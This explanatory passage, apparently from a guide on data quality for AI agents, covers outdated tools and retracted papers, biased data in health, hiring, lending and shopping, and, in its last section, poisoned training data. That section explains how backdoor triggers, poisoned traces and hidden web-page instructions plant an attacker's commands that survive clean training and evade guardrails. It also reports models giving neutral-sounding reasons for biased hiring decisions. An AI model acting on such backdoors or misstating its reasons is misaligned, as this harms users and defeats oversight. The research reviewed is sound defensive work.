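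Agents' tools change quickly too. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the release histories of 515 such servers and found that developers had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. They then simulated similar changes on 123 servers and tested 12 models. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outdated knowledge may explain only part of these drops, since the agents could read the new tool descriptions. The researchers had also written the tasks for the original tools, and adding or modifying tools hurt performance most.

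An agent's saved experience also becomes outdated. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) found that when tools changed, agents that relied on memory strategies designed for a fixed setting often used fewer tools but completed fewer tasks. *TimeWarp* (2026), which runs the same web tasks on six versions of each site, found that trained agents' skills did not carry over to new versions.

Some of these failures are easy to detect. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed fields, left old examples in tool descriptions and added similar-looking tools. The added tools caused most of the errors. A small Qwen model got 67 calls wrong that it had got right before the changes, and a simple format check flagged 65 of them. Sending the flagged calls back with an explanation of the error fixed most of them.

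Software changes are most dangerous when they raise no error. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a newer version of Python that adds decimals more accurately, so its totals no longer match the ones already in the ledger. They studied 60 documented changes of this sort and listed possible repairs to the affected programs. A check that used only typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. One unusual input, written from the release notes, cut that to 6.5%. This input worked less well on whole programs written by GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. The model wrote few wrong programs, but 48% of the wrong ones that ran without an error still passed the check.

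### Retracted research

A retracted paper may have been wrong from the start, but its standing became outdated when the journal withdrew it from the accepted literature. An assistant whose data includes the paper but not the retraction notice will keep citing it.

In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in April 2017, but didn't mention the retraction. The training cutoff is a poor explanation because the notice was nine years old. Human authors also cite retracted work, and 19 of the retracted paper's 94 citations came after the retraction.

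Larger tests show similar failures:

- Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 prominent retracted articles. They wrongly said that 82% to 88% of them had not been retracted.
- Thelwall and colleagues had earlier asked ChatGPT to assess 217 articles with retractions or other published concerns, 30 times each. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problem.
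- *AI misuse of retracted literature* posed one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted work and Grok 3 based 53 on it. DeepSeek did so once.
- *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested nine free tools. The best, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of 15 retracted articles correctly, and three products sold specifically for scientific work did particularly badly.

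DeepSeek's single case may not mean that it recognised retractions, because a model can't cite a retracted paper it never finds. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports that ChatGPT was best at identifying which article a question was about.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems as one minus the share of their supporting citations that go to retracted papers without a warning. Because retractions are rare, a system that cites widely and never checks for retractions would often score about 0.998. The score is useful only on disputed topics, where retracted papers cluster.

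### Zillow: old prices or a bad forecast?

People often cite Zillow as a case of bad data ruining an automated business. The US property company bought homes directly, renovated them and resold them months later, using a pricing model (not a language-model agent) to help set its offers. On November 2, 2021, it announced it was closing this programme. It wrote down about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for.

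Old price data alone would have caused the opposite problem for most of that year, because prices were rising. If a home is worth $400,000 and the market is rising 1.5% a month, month-old data values it at about $394,000, so the buyer bids too low and loses the house. To overpay, the buyer has to assume that prices will keep rising at the same rate. If it expects four more months of 1.5% growth, it predicts a sale at $424,500. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the home sells for about $408,100, which is $16,400 less than predicted.

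The 1.5% could be called an outdated fact, since it had once been true. Fresher sales data would have revealed the slowdown sooner and prevented some later purchases. But even perfect data on the day of purchase wouldn't have included the price four months later, and Zillow itself blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Business choices made the error more expensive. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Zillow had raised its offers to buy more homes, and a renovation backlog made it hold homes longer, which gave prices more time to move. Zillow's announcement didn't divide the $304 million among these causes. Stale data was probably a minor cause, and the case is better evidence about forecasting and scale.

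### What the remedies cost

Expiry dates are the easiest remedy. If last year's price list carries the date December 31, software can drop it from search results on January 1. But the date is a guess about when the fact will change, and it can be too late or too early. A supplier may raise prices in June, or may keep the old list in force until March, in which case the agent has no price at all. Ranking older documents lower can also push current ones out of the top results. In Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, it cut the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five from 88% to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current one from 87% to 70%.

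Timestamps take up little storage and, as Murshed's results show, can be very effective when they are included in the model's input. But they have to record the right date. If a clerk fixes a typo in last year's price list, the file's "last modified" date makes the list look like the newest one. The agent needs the date the prices took effect, which someone has to enter.

If updates arrive in order, the software can overwrite the old version instead of relying on dates, but it must detect when two records describe the same fact. Murshed's simplest method, which matched full names, ranked the current version first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short names ("Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard"), the figure fell to 16.9%. Overwriting also destroys the history, which an accounts department may need for an audit.

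More frequent refreshing costs money each time. *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (2010) argues that the best interval depends on how often the content changes and what a refresh costs. The staleness model gives a rule of thumb. If a refresh costs c and a wrong copy costs s per year for as long as it stays wrong, the yearly cost at short intervals is about c/T + sλT/2, which is lowest when

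T = √(2c/(sλ)).

If a refresh costs $2, a wrong price costs $10 a day and the price changes once a year, the best refresh interval is about 12 days. A price that changes four times as often needs refreshing only twice as often.

With live lookup, the agent reads the source when it needs the data instead of using a stored copy. This adds a call to each task and requires the source to be working. Liu and colleagues checked publicly hosted tool servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in three months. A company's own ledger should be far more reliable, but the agent still needs a rule for what to do when the source doesn't respond.

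Even when the invoice agent looks up live data, the data can change before the agent submits the payment. The clinic trials suggest that a reminder to check again is a weak safeguard. A safer design would have the payment software fetch the contract price and bank details itself when the agent submits the payment, and reject the payment if either has changed since the agent read them.

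## Biased data

Bias is systematic error that affects some people or suppliers more than others. Data can be biased even when it is accurate and up to date.

Random errors are easier to handle than bias because they average out as more data is collected, whereas more data from the same source does not reduce bias. If clerks' typing errors are as likely to raise an amount as to lower it, the typical error in the average of n invoices shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many invoices make it ten times smaller.

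Suppose foreign and domestic suppliers each send 10,000 invoices, and 2% of each group's invoices are fraudulent. Auditors check half of the foreign invoices and a tenth of the domestic ones, so they find 100 foreign frauds and 20 domestic ones. If the invoice agent learns from these cases and treats unchecked invoices as honest, it will rate foreign invoices five times as risky as domestic ones. Ten times as many invoices, audited at the same rates, would give 1,000 cases against 200, so the agent would have more evidence for the same wrong ratio.

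### Where bias comes from

The auditors' cases are an unrepresentative sample. *Toward equitable digital health* gives the example of an algorithm trained mainly on data from urban hospitals, which may perform poorly for rural patients. More data does help here, provided it comes from the patients or invoices missing from the sample.

Bias can also enter through labels, the answers that training examples teach a model to predict. If supervisors rated women's work unfairly, a model that learns to predict those ratings will learn the unfairness. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues point out in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that hiring algorithms often predict such ratings or past employment decisions, and that policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where police look for it.

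A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the developer wants to predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* counts a biased proxy as a kind of "label bias", but a proxy can mislead even when nobody judged anyone unfairly. A count of billing disputes may be exact but still a poor measure of a supplier's honesty, because a supplier that sends more invoices will have more disputes.

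Feedback occurs when a system's decisions become its next training data. Suppose the company lets the agent distribute next year's 6,000 invoice checks in proportion to the frauds found this year. With 100 foreign cases and 20 domestic ones, the agent assigns 5,000 checks to foreign invoices and 1,000 to domestic ones, as the auditors did. If fraud rates haven't changed, it again finds about 100 foreign frauds and 20 domestic ones. Each year's results seem to confirm the previous year's, although the fraud rate is the same in both groups.

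### The health algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known study of a bad proxy, from 2019, examined a conventional prediction algorithm, not a language model. US health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They applied such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the risk scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The system automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker, on average, to get the same score.

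The algorithm didn't use race as an input. It predicted the next year's medical costs, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. As a forecast of costs, the algorithm treated the groups about equally. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

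To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The study's abstract calls this "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which is easy to misread as the share of all Black patients who got help.)

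The researchers also trained new algorithms on the same hospital's data with different targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7% when the target was the number of active chronic conditions. The second algorithm's group accounted for 12.1% of the hospital's total costs instead of 16.5%, which is a small drawback if the aim is to find sick people.

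Human review did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores, a difference that chance could easily explain. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reports that the researchers believed the system probably widened the original disparity, because it steered extra care towards people who already received more.

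The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Audits of hiring

Lawsuits, including Mobley v. Workday, already allege that employers' screening software discriminates against applicants. Researchers test language models for bias in screening by giving them applications that differ only in the applicant's name, a method borrowed from field experiments on hiring.

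*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models by giving each one 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings and asking whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured distinctively White names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by as much as 3.01 points. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern, ranging from 1.92 points in favour of men in GPT-3.5-turbo to 5.80 in favour of women in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

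Gao and colleagues think changes in fine-tuning explain the reversal. If so, the direction of a model's bias depends at least as much on the examples developers use in fine-tuning as on the prejudices in its pretraining text. But a single 2023 model is weak evidence of how models behaved before 2024.

A simple test may also miss bias that appears in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with models that showed almost no bias when the prompt told them not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer might include, such as a description of company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing names was not enough, because the models also reacted to colleges with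 mostly Black students. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for the biased decisions. Editing the models' internal activations so that the part associated with race or gender took a neutral value worked better, keeping every gap below 2.5 points.

Pay estimates, by contrast, tend to favor men. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary for each. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. However, the versions also differed in wording, with men more likely to be described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". Where the researchers could detect an effect of name, title and pronouns alone, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

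In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no effect of names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste. A gap of one or two points would be hard to detect in a sample of that size. They also found that when a model compared two résumés, the reading order significantly affected its choice.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the wording of the job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs (2026)* found that inclusive wording gave non-White candidates an advantage, while language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. Some of the disagreement may reflect sensitivity to small edits rather than bias. *Small Changes, Large Consequences (2025)* found that edits unrelated to demographics also moved candidates considerably in the rankings. A model this sensitive will treat two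 matched candidates differently quite often, so the differences show bias only if they consistently favour the same group over many pairs.

### Audits of lending and shopping

A lending audit found the largest gaps. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four models two versions of each of 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had denied. The applicant's finances stayed the same, but one version placed the home in a neighbourhood with many minority residents and the other in a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar relative income. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applications placed the home in a mostly White neighbourhood.

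The fourth model, Mistral 7B, denied both versions at nearly the same rate but gave more reasons for denying the minority version. A finance-specialised version of Llama cited credit history as a reason for denial more often in minority neighbourhoods, even though the prompt contained no credit information.

Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, while telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The models were small and had no credit scores, so they may have relied on the neighbourhood more than a lender's system would. The prompt also stated the percentage of minority residents. A lender could leave that out, though a model might still infer it from an address.

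Bias also affects which companies get business. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, collected 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions from three AI search engines. The most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Popular brands may simply be better, so the researchers also had four models rank five product pages and changed only the names on one of them. The page ranked 0.44 places lower with an invented brand and product than with the real ones. Rewriting it more persuasively, without changing the facts, gained only 0.02 places. A new bracket manufacturer could face the same disadvantage with a purchasing agent, even if its brackets match an established supplier's in every respect. (Some companies try to gain an advantage by planting favourable notes in agents' memories.)

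Shopping agents' preferences also vary by model and depend on where a product is listed. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a mock online shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. All three favoured products in the top row, and an instruction to ignore position made little difference. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong preference for the first option in more recent tests. An agent can therefore favour the product listed first even when the sellers' data is flawless.

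### Selection rates and retraining

In 1978, US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rough test for unequal hiring outcomes. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate and treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of a possible problem.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and a screening agent invites 60 from A and 42 from B. The ratio is

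42% ÷ 60% = 0.70,

which fails the test. The agent would have to invite 48 people from B to pass.

The same gap in percentage points can pass or fail the rule depending on how selective the employer is. Rates of 60% and 57% give a ratio of 0.95, while 6% and 3% give 0.50. So the three-point gaps that Gao and colleagues found could be minor or serious. The New York mortgage gap would fail if the rule covered lending, since approval rates of 45.3% and 66.0% give a ratio of 0.69. With few applicants, chance can decide the result. If the agent invites five of ten people from group A, inviting four of ten from group B passes and inviting three fails.

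Now suppose the two groups are equally qualified and the company retrains the agent on the people it invited. If the new agent just imitates the old one, the ratio stays at 0.70. It gets worse if the agent keeps its original preference and also learns to favour applicants who resemble earlier successful ones. Assume that this learned preference equals the previous round's ratio, that the two preferences multiply, and that the company always invites 102 people:

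| Round | Invited from A | Invited from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 68 | 34 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 76 | 26 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 82 | 20 | 0.24 |

After n rounds the ratio is 0.70^n. It falls this fast only because we assume that the preferences multiply, and real systems may drift more slowly or not at all. Monaco and colleagues warn of a similar loop for brands, but they did not retrain any models in their experiments.

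The deeper problem is that the company never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. Training the model on later job performance instead of on invitations could help. If applicants from group B had to meet a higher standard, those who were hired would tend to perform better than their colleagues from group A, and the model could learn from that difference. The company could also hold a few extra interviews with rejected applicants chosen at random.

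### Discrimination without biased data

People sometimes cite iTutorGroup as a case of biased AI. According to the EEOC (2023), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the tutoring company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The agency said the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. In the agency's account, reported by HR Dive, one applicant was rejected immediately, then offered an interview after reapplying a day or so later with a more recent birth date. The company denied the allegations and paid $365,000 to settle.

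On the EEOC's account, the applicants gave their real ages and the software followed an explicit rule. More accurate birth dates would not have prevented the discrimination. The settlement barred the company from screening by age or asking for birth dates before making a job offer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Removing an input works well against a rule that depends on it, but less well against a model that can use other data as a substitute, as the health algorithm did without any data on race.

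Accurate data can also produce unequal outcomes, even when nobody intends them. Suppose a warehouse job requires a forklift licence, and 60% of applicants from one group have one but only 30% from another do. An agent that checks licences perfectly will select applicants from the second group at half the rate of the first. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the job needs the licence and perhaps on why fewer people in the second group have one.

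The health algorithm belongs partly with these cases. Its cost figures were accurate, and a hospital could safely have used them to forecast its budget, but they were biased as a measure of illness. Whether data is biased therefore depends on how it is used.

### Why fairness measures conflict

There are several reasonable ways to define fair treatment, and they conflict when groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group that is actually qualified. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from group A are qualified and 20 of 100 from group B, and an agent screens them with equal accuracy in two respects:

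| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 50 | 20 |
| Invited applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Qualified applicants who get an invitation | 80% | 80% |
| Unqualified applicants who get an invitation | 20% | 5% |

An invitation means the same thing for both groups, and qualified people have the same chance of getting one. Yet an unqualified person from A is four times as likely to get through as one from B. This follows from arithmetic. If p is the base rate, t the share of qualified people invited and v the share of invited people who are qualified, the share of unqualified people invited is

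t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If t and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless the agent makes no mistakes (v = 1) or invites nobody. The agent could invite 20% of unqualified people from B as well, but then only half of its invitations to B would go to qualified people.

Better data can ease this conflict. With perfect information, the agent would invite all 50 qualified people from A, all 20 from B and nobody else, so every percentage in the table would match. But the selection rates would still be 50% and 20%, a ratio of 0.40, which fails the four-fifths test. To invite 35 people from each group, the agent would have to turn down 15 qualified people from A and invite 15 unqualified people from B.

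Whether cleaner data would fix the problem therefore depends on where the base rates come from. If group B's 20% reflects years of unfair ratings and the true figure is also 50%, correcting the ratings removes the conflict. More precise cost records, however, would have preserved the health algorithm's bias. Mic's *Popular health care algorithm shows bias against Black patients, study finds* quotes Obermeyer saying the fix was "not with new data" but with a new prediction target. If the 20% is real, the employer still has to choose between inviting 50 and 20 people and inviting 35 of each, however accurate the records are.

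## Deliberately poisoned training data

Most research on deliberately poisoned training data focuses on backdoors, because ordinary tests usually reveal poisoning that degrades a whole model. The main questions are how an attacker could plant a backdoor and whether anyone would catch it.

### What a backdoor is

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define a backdoored policy as one that switches between two others. Let o be everything the agent observes at one step, and let t be the trigger. Then

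π(o) = π_attack(o) if o contains t,

π(o) = π_normal(o) if it does not.

Suppose the invoice agent has a backdoor triggered by an unusual delivery code. It pays every supplier correctly until an invoice with that code arrives, and then it sends the money to the attacker's account. The invoice contains no hidden instruction, and the code would mean nothing to a clerk or to a different model.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. They also check how often the agent does it without the trigger. An attacker wants the first rate near 100% and the second near zero.

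Tests with ordinary inputs miss backdoors because a backdoored agent handles those inputs just as a normal one does. If the delivery code that triggers the backdoor appears by chance on one invoice in a million, a test of 10,000 invoices has about a 1% chance of including it, and someone would still have to notice the one wrong payment.

Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives 8 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 250 years. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier work by Anthropic.

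### 250 documents at every model size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time. The experiments tested an assumption that researchers held until recently, that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models looked fairly safe, because even a small percentage of an enormous dataset is a lot of text.

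The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and trained additional models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained every combination three times.

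The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while text without the trigger stayed coherent. With 100 documents, the attack did not work.

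The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column of this table shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if the percentage had been what mattered:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
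| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

In earlier experiments, researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length, which would take a large operation to produce and publish. One person with a language model could produce 250 in an afternoon. Larger datasets also draw on more sources, so the attacker has more places to plant the 250 documents.

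Clean text probably doesn't weaken the effect of the poisoned documents because almost none of it contains the trigger, so little of it contradicts them. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference to the attack.

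The result has limits that people who quote the number 250 often leave out. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. An invoice agent that writes gibberish would fail to pay a supplier, which is less harmful than paying a thief. A second backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German, slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and three cases were too few to explain why.

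Souly and colleagues also did not put their models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so they could not say whether a backdoor would survive it. They did not study backdoors that make agents take harmful actions, leaving that to future work.

### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

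The backdoor survived all the clean training. Afterwards, the largest model issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on one company's machines, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place in text the agent would read. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger (at most 0.06% of samples). The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

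The researchers arrived at 92.7% by giving the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counting the attack as successful if any of them worked. The success rate per attempt could be much lower. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a rate of 8% would be enough to produce that figure. That may be enough for an attacker, since a busy agent sees similar inputs thousands of times, but the attacker couldn't rely on any single attempt working.

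The attack also took far more poisoned data than the gibberish one. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the dataset contained about 500,000 short poisoned documents. With 2,500 of them, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, again counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Those 2,500 documents hold roughly as much text as the 250 longer ones that produced gibberish at every model size. The models and triggers differ too much for a strict comparison, but the 250-document figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of how many documents it takes to hijack an agent.

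The file-path trigger worked more often in larger models. Its success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%, although all three were trained on the same amount of text. Poisoned documents that looked like ordinary technical prose also worked far better than imitation transcripts of an agent misbehaving, which succeeded only 3.2% of the time. A filter that looks for suspicious transcripts would therefore catch the weaker attack.

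### Poisoned traces

Fine-tuning data is a smaller target. Developers often build it by having a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks, recording its steps, and training a cheaper "student" model on them. Boisvert and colleagues, mostly at ServiceNow and the Mila research institute, tested three ways to attack this process on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses tools to handle customer service for a shop or an airline. In WebArena, it completes tasks on websites. In both, the attacker tried to make the agent send private information to an outside server.

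The simplest way for an attacker to plant a backdoor is to supply the traces used for training. The researchers added poisoned traces to about 4,000 clean ones from the τ-Bench shop and trained a model with 7 billion parameters. With 40 poisoned traces, the backdoor never worked. With 80 it worked about 1% of the time, and with 100, or 2.5% of the data, it worked 97% of the time. On WebArena, 225 poisoned examples were the fewest that had any effect, and with 454, or 1% of the data, the backdoor worked 99.1% of the time.

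The jump from 1% to 97% is steep, and where it occurs probably depends on the model and the training settings. It suggests that a developer can't test a sample of a dataset and extrapolate, because half of a dangerous dataset could look safe.

Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded about 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

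### Poisoned environments

An attacker can also poison the traces without editing the dataset directly, by hiding an instruction in a web page or tool result that the teacher will probably read. The teacher follows the instruction while doing its task, the recording includes the harmful action, and the student learns from the recording.

In the web experiment, other models first labeled each trace with a goal and judged whether the trace made sense, and the developer kept only those with high scores. Even so, 1,242 poisoned examples passed this filter, making up 2.3% of the data. After training, the student obeyed the hidden instruction 91.65% of the time, up from 41%. On τ-Bench, where 5% of the traces were poisoned, the rate rose from 17% to 100%.

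The trigger in these tests was the hidden instruction itself, so the attack made agents much more likely to follow a particular prompt injection. Such an attack is less stealthy than a backdoor triggered by a harmless-looking code, but it spreads further than an ordinary injection. For example, if a software vendor collects training traces by letting a strong model pay bills on real supplier websites, a supplier that hides an instruction on its site could influence the agent at every company that buys the vendor's product, including companies it has never billed.

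Boisvert and colleagues ran the poisoned data through four guardrail models, which developers use to flag harmful content. When the attacker supplied the traces directly, the best guardrail caught less than 8% of the poisoned examples on either benchmark. On τ-Bench, it also flagged 51.8% of the harmless examples, because customer service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers.

One guardrail did much better on the poisoned web pages, catching 69.3% of the bad examples with no false alarms. More than 370 would still have remained, above the 225 at which the direct attack began to work. Guardrails that watched the trained agents at work made little difference either. Sending customer details to a web address is a normal part of many agents' jobs, and a guardrail that looks at one action can't easily tell whether this address is the right one. (Screening methods have improved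 since, and they have problems of their own.)

The trained agents also appeared successful. The student completed 43.8% of τ-Bench tasks, up from 22.6% before training, so a developer who checked only that score would have released it.

### Models that arrive with a backdoor

Many companies start from a free model that someone else trained. Boisvert and colleagues simulated this by further training heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean examples. The backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena.

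Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, didn't remove the hidden behaviour. In a separate test, three rounds on 200 clean tasks raised task completion from 35.4% to 45.3% and left attack success at 99.6%. The model got its reward for finishing the task, and none of the tasks contained the trigger, so nothing in the training discouraged the hidden behaviour. A defence that looks for unusual activity inside the model flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless web tasks.

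In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied the same danger in coding agents. The researchers, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, played an attacker who adds a backdoor to a free model and republishes it as an improved version. They used two Qwen models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read, the model issued a command that deleted the user's files, leaked their typed commands or opened the machine to remote access.

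The attack needed a lot of poison. The researchers tested it on five popular software projects that were not in the training data, using one of the three malicious commands to compare poison rates. At rates of 10% or less, the backdoor never worked on these projects, though it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. For all three commands, success was 33–63% at a rate of 25% and 84–95% at a rate of 50%. (The rates compare poisoned examples with the original clean ones. The researchers also added a matching clean example for each poisoned one, so at 50%, a quarter of the final dataset was poisoned.)

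An attacker couldn't reach those proportions by scattering documents around the web, but one who publishes a whole model can choose any proportion. The clean set had about 2,400 solved tasks, so a rate of 10% would mean roughly 240 poisoned examples. A couple of hundred were enough for the attack to work in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, which tested agents on tasks much closer to the training data.

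Poisoning made the models worse at normal coding, which might have revealed the attack. A short round of reinforcement learning reversed much of this decline in the smaller model. Its score on one benchmark fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning, then rose to 35.6% after the extra training, while attack success reached 96.2%. A user comparing the original and poisoned models on this benchmark would have had a reason to pick the poisoned one. The larger model stayed below its original scores on both benchmarks, partly because it ran out of time more often.

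The backdoor also worked in software it wasn't trained for. Syros and colleagues trained it for Claude Code, a program that lets a model work as a coding agent, where the smaller model's backdoor worked 97% of the time. It still worked 74% of the time in a program called Pi and 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex.

The poisoned examples included written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. When the researchers removed this reasoning, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar projects dropped to 1% for one model and zero for the other. If the backdoor depends on the model writing about it, a company that reads its agents' reasoning may be able to catch it. The researchers did not test larger models, which may not need the reasoning.

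Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), an attacker could turn a capable model into a sleeper agent without poisoning its training data, by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, although advanced AI agents can detect such edits. A developer who can vouch for every training example therefore still has to make sure that nobody changed the model afterwards.

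### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data created a backdoor, even though it seems like an obvious remedy, or at worst a harmless one.

Their main experiment relies on an effect from earlier research, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even when the output shows no sign of it. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name (the trigger). They trained a fresh copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists to the training data from a model without the German instruction, for users with other names or none, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger name and never when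 it didn't.

The effect was not limited to number lists:

| Experiment | Unwanted behaviour with the trigger, poison only | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists, answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
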